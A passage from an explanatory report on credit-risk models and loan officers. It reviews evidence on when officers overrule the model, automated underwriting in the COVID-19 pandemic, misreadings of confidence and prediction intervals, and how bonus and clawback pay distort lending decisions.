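Where lenders were competing, the slider did harm by the usual measures of credit risk. Costello and her co-authors looked separately at customers who bought on credit from an above-average number of suppliers. For these customers, payment was worse among lenders with the slider than in the control group, and Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. But total orders also grew by 68% more. Costello and her co-authors suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk to win business.

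Overruling the model can be sensible for a supplier that sells on credit. Suppose a flour mill sells the bakery flour for 100 that cost 80 to produce. The mill gains 20 if the bakery pays and loses 80 if it does not, so it breaks even at a default rate of 20%, far above the 7.7% for the bank loan in the earlier example. A model that predicts only late payment leaves out the mill's profit margin. A lender who overrules it may be correcting for that omission, even if overdue balances rise.

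The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The researchers had order data only for each lender as a whole, so they could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers who received the riskier credit. Some of the order figures were customers' own projections. A bank also has less to gain from this kind of risk-taking, because it doesn't sell goods to its borrowers.

The better payment from opaque firms is the stronger result, but it also has limits. Two months is a short time, and a balance a few days overdue is much less serious than a default on a bank loan. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. Suppliers may also know their customers unusually well, since they see every order and may visit more often than a bank would. A loan officer who sees the baker once a year might have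 less to add to the model.

### When the economy changes

A model learns from past borrowers, so a sudden change in the economy can make its estimates wrong for many applicants at once. A person who reads about a lockdown can lend more carefully the same day. Khoei tested whether this gives human underwriters an advantage, using American car loans made before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

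Lenders usually give people and machines different kinds of applications, so a simple comparison of the two is misleading. But at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the share of loans underwritten automatically jumps at certain credit scores. At Nissan it rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and at Volkswagen by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. Borrowers just below and just above these thresholds were alike in income and other characteristics, so the jump works somewhat like random assignment. Khoei's comparison covers nearly 180,000 new-car loans issued between 2018 and 2022, all to borrowers whose scores were within 20 points of a threshold.

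With detailed controls, crossing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points. The method in effect divides the difference in default rates at the threshold by that shift. For example, if the default rate were 0.8 points higher just above the threshold and 8% of loans had shifted from human to automated decisions, the estimated effect of automation on those loans would be a 10-point increase in the default rate.

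Among loans made before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human underwriting. Among loans made afterwards, automated ones did worse:

| Time since the loan was made | Change in automated loans' default rate, relative to human-underwritten loans |
|---|---|
| 12 months | +3.6 percentage points |
| 24 months | +9.1 percentage points |
| 36 months | +14.3 percentage points |

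The 12-month result is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The 36-month result meets the 5% standard, but its size is hard to take literally, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 26 points. Khoei's data are therefore better evidence that automated underwriting got worse than of how much worse it got. The estimates for loans made before the pandemic are just as imprecise, so they don't establish that people and machines were equally good in stable times.

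After the pandemic began, automated loans also became larger than human-underwritten ones, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Khoei thinks this happened because human underwriters tightened their terms while the automated systems kept lending as before. Payment holidays and government support had temporarily raised many credit scores, and an underwriter could allow for this, or for likely layoffs in a borrower's industry. The data include the loans but not the underwriters' reasoning, so this explanation is an inference. Interest rates also became higher on automated loans, which Khoei thinks may have caused some of the extra defaults.

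To look beyond the thresholds, Khoei compared lenders that automated all their decisions with lenders that automated only some, in a sample of about 4.5 million loans. The 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders. This comparison is less reliable because the two groups had very different customers. Before the pandemic, the default rate was 2.2% at the fully automated lenders and 8.3% at the mixed lenders.

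The extra defaults at fully automated lenders were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the machine outperformed people by the widest margin when borrowers had low credit scores and heavy debts. So a lender that automates decisions about risky borrowers because the machine does best with them in normal times may be relying on it for the loans where it does worst in a crisis.

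### Online lenders in March 2020

Lenders that rely entirely on models may also stop lending when conditions change. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied a platform that connects small American firms with online lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Lenders barely changed their terms for the firms most exposed to the pandemic, and did not shift credit towards applicants with higher scores. Many then stopped lending, and offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak. Traditional banks, which also use soft information, kept lending.

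Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then withdrew. If so, a lender that had only a model could carry on or stop, but had no way to lend more carefully.

*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021), an earlier draft on the same episode, argued instead that the lenders mainly ran short of money. Online lenders depend on credit facilities and on investors who buy their loans, whereas banks have deposits, which tend to grow in a crisis. According to the draft, the lenders with the riskiest customers generally dropped out first. More cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom less cautious ones had turned down. That is hard to explain if the problem was doubt about the applicants, since cautious lenders should have been the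 first to refuse them.

Both explanations may be partly right, but the episode supports discretion less strongly than Khoei's evidence on car loans does. It shows that lenders withdrew, but it doesn't show that officers would have chosen good borrowers if the decision had been theirs. Withdrawing may also have been the right decision for a lender that could no longer rely on its model or its funding.

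### Can better models replace this knowledge?

A lender can retrain a model that has gone wrong, and Khoei's data suggest that this eventually works. The gap in defaults narrowed when Khoei extended the comparison to three years after the start of the pandemic, probably because lenders had updated their systems. But retraining requires repayment records from the new conditions, and a lender has to wait 12 months to learn how many of its new borrowers default within 12 months.

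Management can tighten the cut-off or cap loan sizes on the first day of a lockdown, without waiting for the model to be retrained. If human underwriters did better in 2020 mainly because they tightened terms for everyone, a policy change could have achieved the same result without discretion. Discretion is more useful than a policy change when a shock affects similar-looking borrowers differently. During a lockdown, one bakery can sell bread through a window, while another with the same accounts depends on wedding cakes. Khoei's results don't show how much of the underwriters' advantage came from telling such borrowers apart.

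Models can also use information that once only a loan officer had. Stein noted as early as 2000 that technology was turning soft information about small firms into hard information. He cited research finding that the average distance between small firms and their bankers grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s, which suggests that meeting in person had become less important. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how technology companies have since used customers' activity on their platforms to make short-term loans to millions of small firms. In 2017, Credit2B introduced the neural network used in the slider experiment, and software has become much better at reading ordinary text since then. If the experiment were repeated today, it might well find fewer firms on which lenders could beat the model.

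Costello and her co-authors distinguish between public and private soft information. A machine can process public information, such as what a bakery posts on Facebook. Private information, such as what the baker tells the loan officer, comes from conversation and reaches the machine only if the officer passes it on.

Some banks let officers add their own knowledge to the credit score, which Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) describe as hardening soft information. But an officer who wants the loan approved has the same reason to exaggerate as the officer in Little Rock. The model usually can't check what the officer reports, and better software for reading the officer's notes doesn't solve this problem.

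A lender might instead plan to use the model in normal times and bring in human underwriters when conditions change. Khoei found that lenders with both automated and human underwriting tried this during the pandemic, but the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei suggests that the existing underwriters had little spare capacity and that new ones would have taken a long time to hire and train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters at all.

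A lender that wants human judgement in a crisis therefore has to employ underwriters before the crisis starts. If Stein is right, it also has to let them make real decisions in the meantime, or they will have no reason to keep learning about borrowers. In normal times, this costs the lender the extra profit it would have made by leaving those decisions to the model. Jansen and colleagues measured that loss at one car lender, but neither they nor Khoei estimated whether the defaults avoided in a crisis would make up for it.

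## The case that loan officers misread the model's uncertainty

The arguments for control and for discretion both depend on the officer understanding the model's output. An officer who misunderstands it can lose the bank money while trying to follow the model. Officers can easily make mistakes when the screen also shows how uncertain an estimate is, because lenders can express uncertainty in several ways that look alike but mean different things.

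### What the officer may see

Suppose the model gives the bakery a PD of 6%. That number already includes the uncertainty about whether the bakery will default, because even a calibrated model can't identify which 6 of every 100 such borrowers will default.

A confidence interval expresses doubt about the 6% itself. In the simplest case, the lender looks up 150 past borrowers like the bakery and finds that nine of them, or 6%, defaulted. Another 150 borrowers of the same kind might easily have produced six defaults, or 13. The textbook margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

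1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 150) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points on either side. This formula is rough when there are so few defaults, and more exact methods give an interval from about 3% to 11%. With 15,000 past borrowers and 900 defaults, the interval would shrink to between 5.6% and 6.4%. The bakery would still have a 6% chance of defaulting.

For a model with many inputs, the lender can refit the model to many random resamples of its past loans and take the middle 95% of the resulting PDs for the bakery. *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models* (Breeden, 2025) lists several alternatives, such as training separate models and using the spread of their predictions.

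The "95%" describes the method used to calculate the interval. If the lender repeatedly drew new samples of past borrowers and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true default rate. The interval accounts only for random variation in which past borrowers are sampled, not for a recession or anything else that makes future borrowers different from past ones.

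A prediction set is a list of possible outcomes for the bakery itself. One way to build it is conformal prediction, which Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*. For a 95% set, the lender could proceed as follows:

1. Fit the model to some past loans and set others aside, say 999 of them.
2. For each loan set aside, calculate how far the model was from what happened. If the borrower repaid, the error is the PD. If the borrower defaulted, the error is one minus the PD. Sort the errors and find the 950th smallest.
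3. For a new applicant, try out both outcomes and keep each one whose error would be no larger than that 950th error.

Sets built this way contain the actual outcome at least 95% of the time if new applicants resemble the borrowers whose loans were set aside. A lender's past loans don't include the applicants it rejected, so the guarantee may fail for the kinds of borrower it used to turn away.

The set for a yes-or-no event can be "repay", "default" or both, or occasionally empty if neither outcome qualifies. Suppose that 40 of the 999 borrowers defaulted, that none had a PD above 50%, and that the 950th error is 0.30. Every applicant with a PD of up to 30% then gets the set "repay". The bakery gets this set, and so does a firm with a PD of 25%, more than three times the break-even rate of 7.7%. The sets are wrong about all 40 defaults but still meet their guarantee, because so few borrowers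 default. If the lender asks for 99% coverage instead, the relevant error might be 0.95, and the bakery's set becomes "repay or default" although nothing about the bakery has changed.

Adams and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only across all cases together, and that coverage may be much lower for some groups. In this example, coverage is zero for the borrowers who default.

Intervals with similar labels can also be calculated differently. Breeden produces a "conformal" interval by making small random changes to an applicant's data, running each altered version through the model, and recording the range of results. That range shows how sensitive the PD is to its inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true default rate. An officer who sees "3% to 11%" on a screen can't tell which calculation produced it.

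### Five ways to misread 3% to 11%

Suppose the bakery's report shows a PD of 6% with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 11%. As before, the bank earns 5 on a loan of 100 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults.

| Default rate | Expected profit on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.05 |
| 6% | 1.10 |
| 7.7% | 0 |
| 11% | −2.15 |

At a PD of 6%, the bank should make the loan. A cautious officer may treat 11% as the forecast, on the principle that a lender should plan for the worst. The loan then seems to lose 2.15, and turning it down costs the bank an expected 1.10. This caution most hurts applicants about whom the lender has little data. A firm in an industry with 15,000 past borrowers would get its loan at the same PD, because the top of its interval is only 6.4%. If the bank has already added a safety margin to its PDs, the officer counts the same uncertainty twice.

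An officer who is keen to lend may instead focus on the 3%. The bakery then seems to earn the bank almost three times what it really does, and the officer may offer it more than it can repay. Bad loans also get through. A loan to a firm with a PD of 9% and an interval from 5% to 15% loses the bank an expected 0.85, but it looks like a good risk to an officer who looks only at the 5%.

Loan officers can also easily mistake a wide interval for a sign of a risky borrower. Imagine a chain of cafés with a PD of 10% and an interval from 9% to 11%. Its interval is much narrower than the bakery's because the bank has lent to many more cafés. An officer who chooses the chain over the bakery because the bank is surer of its PD gives up an expected gain of 1.10 and takes on an expected loss of 1.50.

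Some officers may give every value between 3% and 11% the same weight. This raises the average to 7% and cuts the expected profit to 0.45. About 41% of the range lies above the break-even rate of 7.7%, so these officers would see a 41% chance that the loan is unprofitable on average. But nine defaults among 150 borrowers fit a true rate of 6% much better than one of 11%. A standard Bayesian calculation, set up to keep the average at 6%, gives about an 18% chance that the true rate exceeds 7.7%.

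The most basic mistake is to read "95%" as the chance that the model is right, or that the borrower will repay. The bank chose this figure, so it is the same on every applicant's report. An officer who reads it as the chance of repayment will expect a profit of 1.75 on every loan, including a loan to a firm with a PD of 20%, on which the bank should expect to lose 8.

The bakery's interval includes the cut-off, so two officers with the same report can reach opposite decisions and both cite the model in support. Adding an interval to the screen could therefore bring back some of the inconsistency that the model was meant to remove.

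### Why one loan doesn't depend on the interval

Suppose the true default rate for bakeries is either 3% or 9%, and the bank considers the two equally likely. The bank's PD estimate is then 6%. The loan earns an expected 3.05 if the true rate is 3% and loses an expected 0.85 if it is 9%. The average of the two is a gain of 1.10, which is also what the bank would expect to earn if it knew the rate was 6%.

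Expected profit, 5 − 65*p*, is linear in *p*, so it depends only on the average value of *p*. A risk-neutral bank (one that cares only about average profit) should make the same decision whether the interval runs from 3% to 11% or from 5.6% to 6.4%.

A bank that fears losses would set a lower cut-off, but it would still need only the PD to decide on a single loan. The bakery will either repay or default, and the chance of default is 6% however the bank arrived at that figure.

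This argument assumes that the PDs are calibrated for borrowers with wide intervals as well as for borrowers in general, which may not be true. If firms with a PD of 6% and a wide interval default at a rate of 8%, an officer is right to be wary of wide intervals. The lender can check this by sorting its past loans by interval width and comparing predicted with actual defaults. If it finds a gap, it should correct the PDs rather than rely on officers to make their own adjustments.

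A wide interval is also not enough reason to hand the decision to a person. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, underwriters did worse relative to the model on the kinds of loan whose defaults were hardest to forecast.

### Decisions that do depend on the interval

The interval matters when the bank can find out more before it decides. Suppose it could buy pooled repayment records that would show whether the true default rate for bakeries is 3% or 9%. It would lend if the rate is 3%, earning an expected $3.05 per $100 lent, and refuse if the rate is 9%, losing nothing. The average is $1.525 per $100, which is $0.425 more than it would earn without the records. The gain is about $1,060 on the bakery's $250,000 loan, or $42,500 if the bank expects 40 such applications. If the interval ran from 5.6% to 6.4%, the records would almost certainly not change the decision, so they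 would be worth almost nothing.

The officer may still have reason to visit the bakery when the interval is narrow. The interval measures uncertainty about the average default rate among similar borrowers, and a visit may help tell the safer ones from the riskier ones.

Uncertainty about the default rate also matters when the bank makes many similar loans, because an error in the estimated rate then affects all of them. The table compares two banks that both lend 100 to each of 1,000 bakeries. The calculation assumes that, given the true rate, the bakeries default independently of one another.

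| What the bank knows about the default rate | Average total profit | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is 6% | 1,100 | Less than 2% |
| It is 3% or 9%, with equal odds | 1,100 | About 47% |

Making more loans protects the first bank, since good and bad luck tend to even out, but it doesn't protect the second if its estimated default rate is wrong. The second bank may want to cap its total lending to bakeries, even though each loan looks worth making. It could also start with a few small loans and raise the limit as repayments come in, since each completed loan gives it more evidence about the true rate.

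The officer handling a single application can do little about this. Managers decide how much to lend to an industry and which data to buy, so the interval is more useful to them than to the officer.

Breeden proposes that lenders check the uncertainty of each forecast before using it. If the uncertainty is too high, the lender should fall back on a simpler model, such as logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. This is sensible where the complex model's default probabilities have proved unreliable. But if those probabilities are still calibrated for the applicants in question, and separate good borrowers from bad ones better than the simpler model does, switching loses useful information.

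### How well trained people understand confidence intervals

Training in statistics may not prevent these misreadings. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. It described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Participants marked six statements about this result as true or false, and all six were false.

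On average, the first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six false statements, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. The researchers did hardly any better than the first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, and those who reported more experience with statistics did no better than the rest. Hoekstra and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a third of students believed that all values inside an interval were equally likely.

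One of the six statements was that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, and 59% of the researchers accepted it. Two psychologists, Miller and Ulrich, objected that the statement is correct under another common meaning of "probability". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that no choice of words makes the statement correct, because the same interval belongs to several groups of intervals that contain the true value at different rates. For a common type of 95% interval, the wider ones contain the true value more than 95% of the time and the narrower ones less. Someone who knows an interval is unusually wide could therefore defend either 95% or a higher figure. Morey and colleagues add that nothing in the survey data suggests that participants had Miller and Ulrich's meaning in mind.

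Even researchers who write such tests disagree about the answers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies. In one of them, researchers tested medical residents and marked as most correct the answer that the true value had a "95% likelihood" of lying in the interval. Hoekstra's group counted almost the same statement as an error. A Spanish team that repeated Hoekstra's survey added two statements that it considered correct, and other researchers have disputed those too.

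The survey's design also makes its results hard to interpret. Participants had to mark every statement true or false, with no "don't know" option. Since every statement was false, someone who guessed, or who tended to agree with whatever sounded technical, would look the same as someone with a firm but mistaken belief.

The disputed error is fairly harmless in lending. An officer who believes the bakery's true default rate has a 95% chance of lying between 3% and 11% is wrong under the theory behind confidence intervals, but may still approve the loan at 6%. Hoekstra and colleagues didn't test the mistakes that would cost a bank money, such as treating 11% as the forecast. Their survey is good evidence that trained people are unsure what an interval means, but only weak evidence of how they would use it.

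The wider literature has much the same gap. A review by Lytsy and colleagues found about a dozen studies of how people read confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants. Students, researchers and clinicians commonly misread the intervals, and seniority did not consistently help. None of the groups the review lists was made up of lenders.

One of the errors in the review could mislead a bank that monitors its model. Many researchers believed that if someone repeated a study, the new average would fall inside the old 95% interval about 95% of the time. The true figure is about 83%, because the new average also varies by chance. A manager who makes the same mistake may see 12% of next year's bakeries default and conclude too quickly that the model has failed.

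### Precise averages and unpredictable outcomes

A narrow interval can mislead in another way. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, ran two experiments in which online participants imagined competing to slide a boulder farthest across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

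Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, each about two metres wide. Others saw a chart of the same data with 95% prediction intervals for single slides, each about 60 metres wide.

| First experiment | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct or break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
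| Average offer to rent it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The results come from 1,743 people who passed an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals seem to have mistaken a precise estimate of the average for a reliable prediction of the next slide. Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the gap between the average offers from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. The second experiment, with 1,830 people, found the same pattern and also tested a larger advantage. When the special boulder's true chance of winning was 76%, people who saw prediction intervals judged it about right, while those who saw confidence intervals still overestimated it.

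A loan officer could make the same mistake with an interval from 5.6% to 6.4%. The narrow interval means that the bank has a precise estimate of the default rate among similar borrowers, but the officer may think the bank can predict what this borrower will do. An officer could therefore be too confident about a borrower with a narrow interval and too worried about one with a wide interval.

Showing a prediction interval instead helped the boulder players, but this doesn't carry over to default. A boulder can slide any distance, so a wide interval shows how unpredictable the slide is. Because a loan has only two outcomes, the corresponding prediction set can only be "repay", "default" or both. The PD itself is a better guide to how unpredictable a single loan is. Prediction intervals could be more useful for amounts, such as what the bank would recover by selling the bakery's ovens.

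The participants were members of the public with no training in the task, and they overpaid for the special boulder even when they saw prediction intervals. Experienced officers might do better because they have seen many apparently safe borrowers default.

### Hospital planners and prediction intervals

Professionals have misread intervals in a planning task close to their own work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied 16 hospital staff, of whom 12 planned shifts as part of their job and four were nurses. The participants used a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent.

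In one version, each forecast appeared as a dark line inside a lighter band that marked a 95% prediction interval. A note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The researchers asked participants to find the days with the lowest or highest uncertainty. They scored answers from 0 to 1, counting both missed days and wrongly named days as errors.

| Question | Average score with the band shown |
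|---|---|
| Which days require action? | 0.94 |
| On which days is the care forecast least uncertain? | 0.38 |
| On which days is the absence forecast most uncertain? | 0.31 |

Participants often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. Some confused the band with the forecast itself. A loan officer making the equivalent mistake would see the 11% at the top of the bakery's interval and conclude that the bakery is a bad risk.

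Another version also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. The score for the most uncertain absence forecasts rose to 0.50, but the score for the least uncertain care forecasts fell to 0.28. With so few participants, these changes may be mostly due to chance.

Misreading the band did little harm to the main task. Participants scored 0.96 on finding the days that required action when they saw no band, and 0.94 when they saw one. But their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. It's hard to say whether that was bad, because people should be less confident in an uncertain forecast. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study can't show whether the planners' confidence moved closer to what the forecasts deserved.

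One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning for spare staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain. A shift planner can respond to a wide interval by adding a nurse, but a loan officer with a fixed cut-off can't make a similar adjustment for a single loan. Even a loan officer who reads the interval correctly may therefore reasonably wonder why it is there.

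### No test of loan officers

No published study appears to have tested how working loan officers use a prediction set or a PD with a confidence interval. Developers have added uncertainty estimates to credit models without such a test. For example, Rambauli, Ravele and Sigauke added them to models of default on home-equity loans in *Application of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification in Credit Risk Assessment*.

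Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have seldom involved lending. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers and listed only four in which people approved loans or judged their risk. Dreyfuss and Hoong have since tested loan specialists, but they varied how finely the risk score was divided and didn't add an uncertainty interval.

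Three other experiments come close:

- In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people classified borrowers from a set of German credit records, and some of them saw a picture of the uncertainty in the AI's prediction. Each of the two possible answers was correct half the time, whereas only a small share of real borrowers default.
- In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the predicted likelihood of repayment. They saw no interval. Approving a loan that went bad carried the same penalty as refusing a good one, so the task lacked a real lender's lopsided payoffs.
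- In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people decided on loan requests with the help of an AI that came with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers derived the score from the model's uncertainty, but it was a single number with no range.

It is also unclear how many loan officers see intervals at work. In the lending studies described so far, officers and underwriters saw a rating, a score, a recommendation or a suggested credit line, or had no model at all. So misread intervals can't explain the bad decisions in those studies, although some officers may well have misunderstood the score or rating.

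## The case that pay and careers decide how the model is used

A loan officer can understand a model's output perfectly and still gain by ignoring it. The bank makes money when borrowers repay, but the officer is paid according to the pay scheme and promoted for what managers can see. When those rewards conflict with the bank's interest in repayment, teaching the officer to read a probability of default correctly doesn't remove the conflict.

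### What a bonus does to the cut-off

Volume-based pay rises with the number or value of loans, whatever their quality. Suppose the bank pays the officer $100 for every loan and takes nothing back if the borrower defaults. The officer then earns the same $100 for approving the bakery, at a PD of 6%, as for approving a firm with a PD of 40%, on which the bank should expect to lose $21 for every $100 it lends.

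Now suppose the bank claws back $1,000 from the officer when a borrower defaults. The officer's expected gain from approving an applicant with a PD of *p* is

100 − 1,000*p*

which is zero at a PD of 10%. The officer now has a reason to look at the PD, but still gains by approving firms between 7.7% and 10%, on which the bank loses money. Cutting the bonus to about $77 closes the gap, because 77/1,000 is 7.7%.

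The officer's break-even PD stops matching the bank's whenever the bank's margin or its loss on a default changes, because the officer's stays at 7.7%. The example also assumes that the officer will certainly pay the clawback. Many loans go bad only after a year or more, and an officer who sees a 30% chance of leaving before then expects to pay an average of $700 per default instead of $1,000. The bank also can't collect money that the officer doesn't have, a constraint that economists call limited liability. A default on the bakery's loan would cost the bank $150,000, far more than it could take from an officer's pay.

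| Pay scheme | Approving pays the officer up to a PD of |
|---|---|
| Bonus of $100, no clawback | 100% |
| Bonus of $100, clawback of $1,000 | 10% |
| Bonus of $77, clawback of $1,000 | 7.7% |
| The same, with a 30% chance that the officer leaves before any default | 11% |
| The same, but the bank can collect only $500 | 15.4% |

If the bank cut the bonus to the amount it could actually claw back, the officer would earn almost the same for a right decision as for a wrong one, and would have little reason to spend an afternoon on an applicant's accounts.

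Fear of blame can make officers rely on a model too much as well as too little. Suppose a default costs the officer $200 if the model favoured the loan, because colleagues accept that anyone would have approved it, and $2,000 if the officer approved it against the model. The model gives one firm a PD of 8%, which counts against the loan, but the officer knows that the true risk is 4%. Approving it would bring the officer a $77 bonus and an expected penalty of $80, so the officer turns it down. The model gives another firm a PD of 6%, which favours the loan, but the officer knows that the true risk is 12%. The expected penalty is only $24, so the officer approves it. By following the model both times, the officer makes the bank miss an expected gain of 2.40 per 100 lent on the first firm and take on an expected loss of 2.80 per 100 on the second.

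A fixed salary doesn't solve this. The only mistakes a lender sees are bad approvals, so a salaried officer who fears blame does best by rejecting any doubtful applicant.

### A bank that paid for volume

In 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014, revised 2017) compares these officers with colleagues who stayed on a fixed salary. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers in 2004 and 2005. The bank selected the officers whose records were in one of two personnel computer systems left over from a merger. This selection wasn't random, but the two groups had looked alike in 2004.

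The officers on the new scheme kept 80% of their old salary and earned a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how fast they decided. Their average pay rose from about $43,000 to $47,300.

The officers didn't bring in the new customers that management had hoped for, as neither the number nor the quality of applications changed noticeably. They made 31% more loans from much the same applications, and the average loan was 15% larger. They lent more than the borrower had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with about 3% among their salaried colleagues. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year rose by 24%, according to the paper's summary. In its main regression, the increase is 1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3%, or 28%.

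With the payoffs used for the bakery, the extra lending would have slightly reduced the bank's profit. Loans that default at a rate of 4.3% earn the bank 2.2 per 100 lent. Making 31% more loans that are 15% larger means lending 151 instead of 100, but at a default rate of 5.5%, these loans earn only 1.4 per 100, or 2.1 in all. That is before subtracting the bonuses and any losses from defaults after the first year. The real payoffs were surely different, but the example shows how a scheme can look successful on lending volume without adding any profit.

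On paper, the approved loans looked no riskier than before, because credit scores, interest rates and the officers' own risk ratings hardly differed between the groups. Agarwal and Ben-David therefore conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable soft information. For example, if a business owner had a good file but interviewed badly, an officer on a bonus might have approved an application that a salaried officer would have turned down.

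If that is right, the officers in effect stopped making high-side overrides, and a manager who watched for departures from the bank's criteria would have seen nothing wrong. The bank required officers to justify any deviation from normal practice, and risk staff monitored local overrides. Officers lost their bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. Branch managers, whose own careers depended on good credit decisions, sat on the committees that approved the loans. But a committee can't easily take a bad interview into account if the officer doesn't mention it.

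The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because nobody recorded the soft information. The estimated weight of business credit scores in approval decisions nearly doubled. The weight of the officer's own rating fell by two-thirds, but that change isn't statistically significant. Some of the extra defaults may also have occurred because larger loans are harder to repay, not because officers neglected soft information.

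An early draft, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trial. It reported the same growth in lending and a 28% rise in defaults, but found that the weight of officers' ratings in approvals had doubled. It attributed the rise in defaults to the officers' greater influence, since their opinions added no information about who would default. The lending process took a day at most according to the draft, but several weeks according to the revision. Both versions found that paying officers by volume led to more, larger and worse loans. It is far less certain whether volume pay made officers rely too much or too little on their own judgement.

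### How pay can break a model

The same trial suggests that a pay scheme can make the model itself less predictive. Agarwal and Ben-David didn't have the bank's own default model, so they estimated one from its 2004 loans, using credit scores, the amount requested and the collateral. They then applied it to loans made in 2005. Loans with higher predicted risk defaulted more often when salaried officers had made them, but the predictions had no detectable relation to defaults among loans made by officers on the bonus.

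The model failed mainly on loans where officers had lent more than the borrower asked for. Officers had seldom made such loans in 2004, so the model had little data on how they performed. Where officers had lent no more than the borrower asked for, the model worked about as well as it did for their salaried colleagues.

A bank that saw a model suddenly fail after working for years might easily, and wrongly, blame the economy or the developers. Refitting the model would help only until officers found another way to increase their volume. At the bank in New England, the risk department noticed the higher defaults within about a year, and in early 2006 management put everyone back on a fixed salary.

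### Indian loan officers under five pay schemes

The New England trial compared only two ways of paying officers. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) tested several more in a laboratory with about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, who were typically 35 years old with ten years of banking experience. The officers reviewed real applications from small businesses for unsecured loans of $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out and could base the officers' pay on the results.

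In each session, an officer judged six applications under one randomly chosen pay scheme. Four came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the lender had rejected. The rejected application counted as a default when pay was calculated. The officers didn't know these proportions. Their pay averaged about one and a half times their normal hourly wage.

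The table gives the schemes in rupees, when 100 rupees were worth about $2. The fourth column uses the break-even calculation from the bonus example. The last two columns are simple averages from the 2012 version of the paper by Cole and colleagues.

| Scheme | Pay for approving a loan: repaid / defaulted | Pay for declining | Approving pays up to a default risk of | Applications approved | Defaulting loans turned down |
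|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 / 0 | 10 | 50% | 72% | 32% |
| Penalty for default | 50 / −100 | 0 | 33% | 69% | 42% |
| Volume bonus | 20 / 20 | 0 | 100% | 84% | 21% |
| Small repayment bonus | 50 / 0 | 0 | 100% | 81% | 20% |
| Large repayment bonus | 100 / 0 | 0 | 100% | 83% | 14% |

The last two schemes pay officers only for loans that perform. Officers earn nothing for declining an application and lose nothing if a loan defaults, so they may as well approve everyone. With the large bonus, they caught only one defaulting loan in seven.

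Under every scheme, officers made the right decision about 65% of the time, slightly less often than if they had approved all six applications (67%). Pay affected the kind of mistakes they made much more than the number. This matters to a lender because approving a bad loan usually costs more than declining a good one. After adjusting for differences between officers and loans, Cole and colleagues estimate that the penalty scheme raised profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan compared with the baseline. The volume bonus cut profit per approved loan by up to 5% of the median loan, which was about $6,400.

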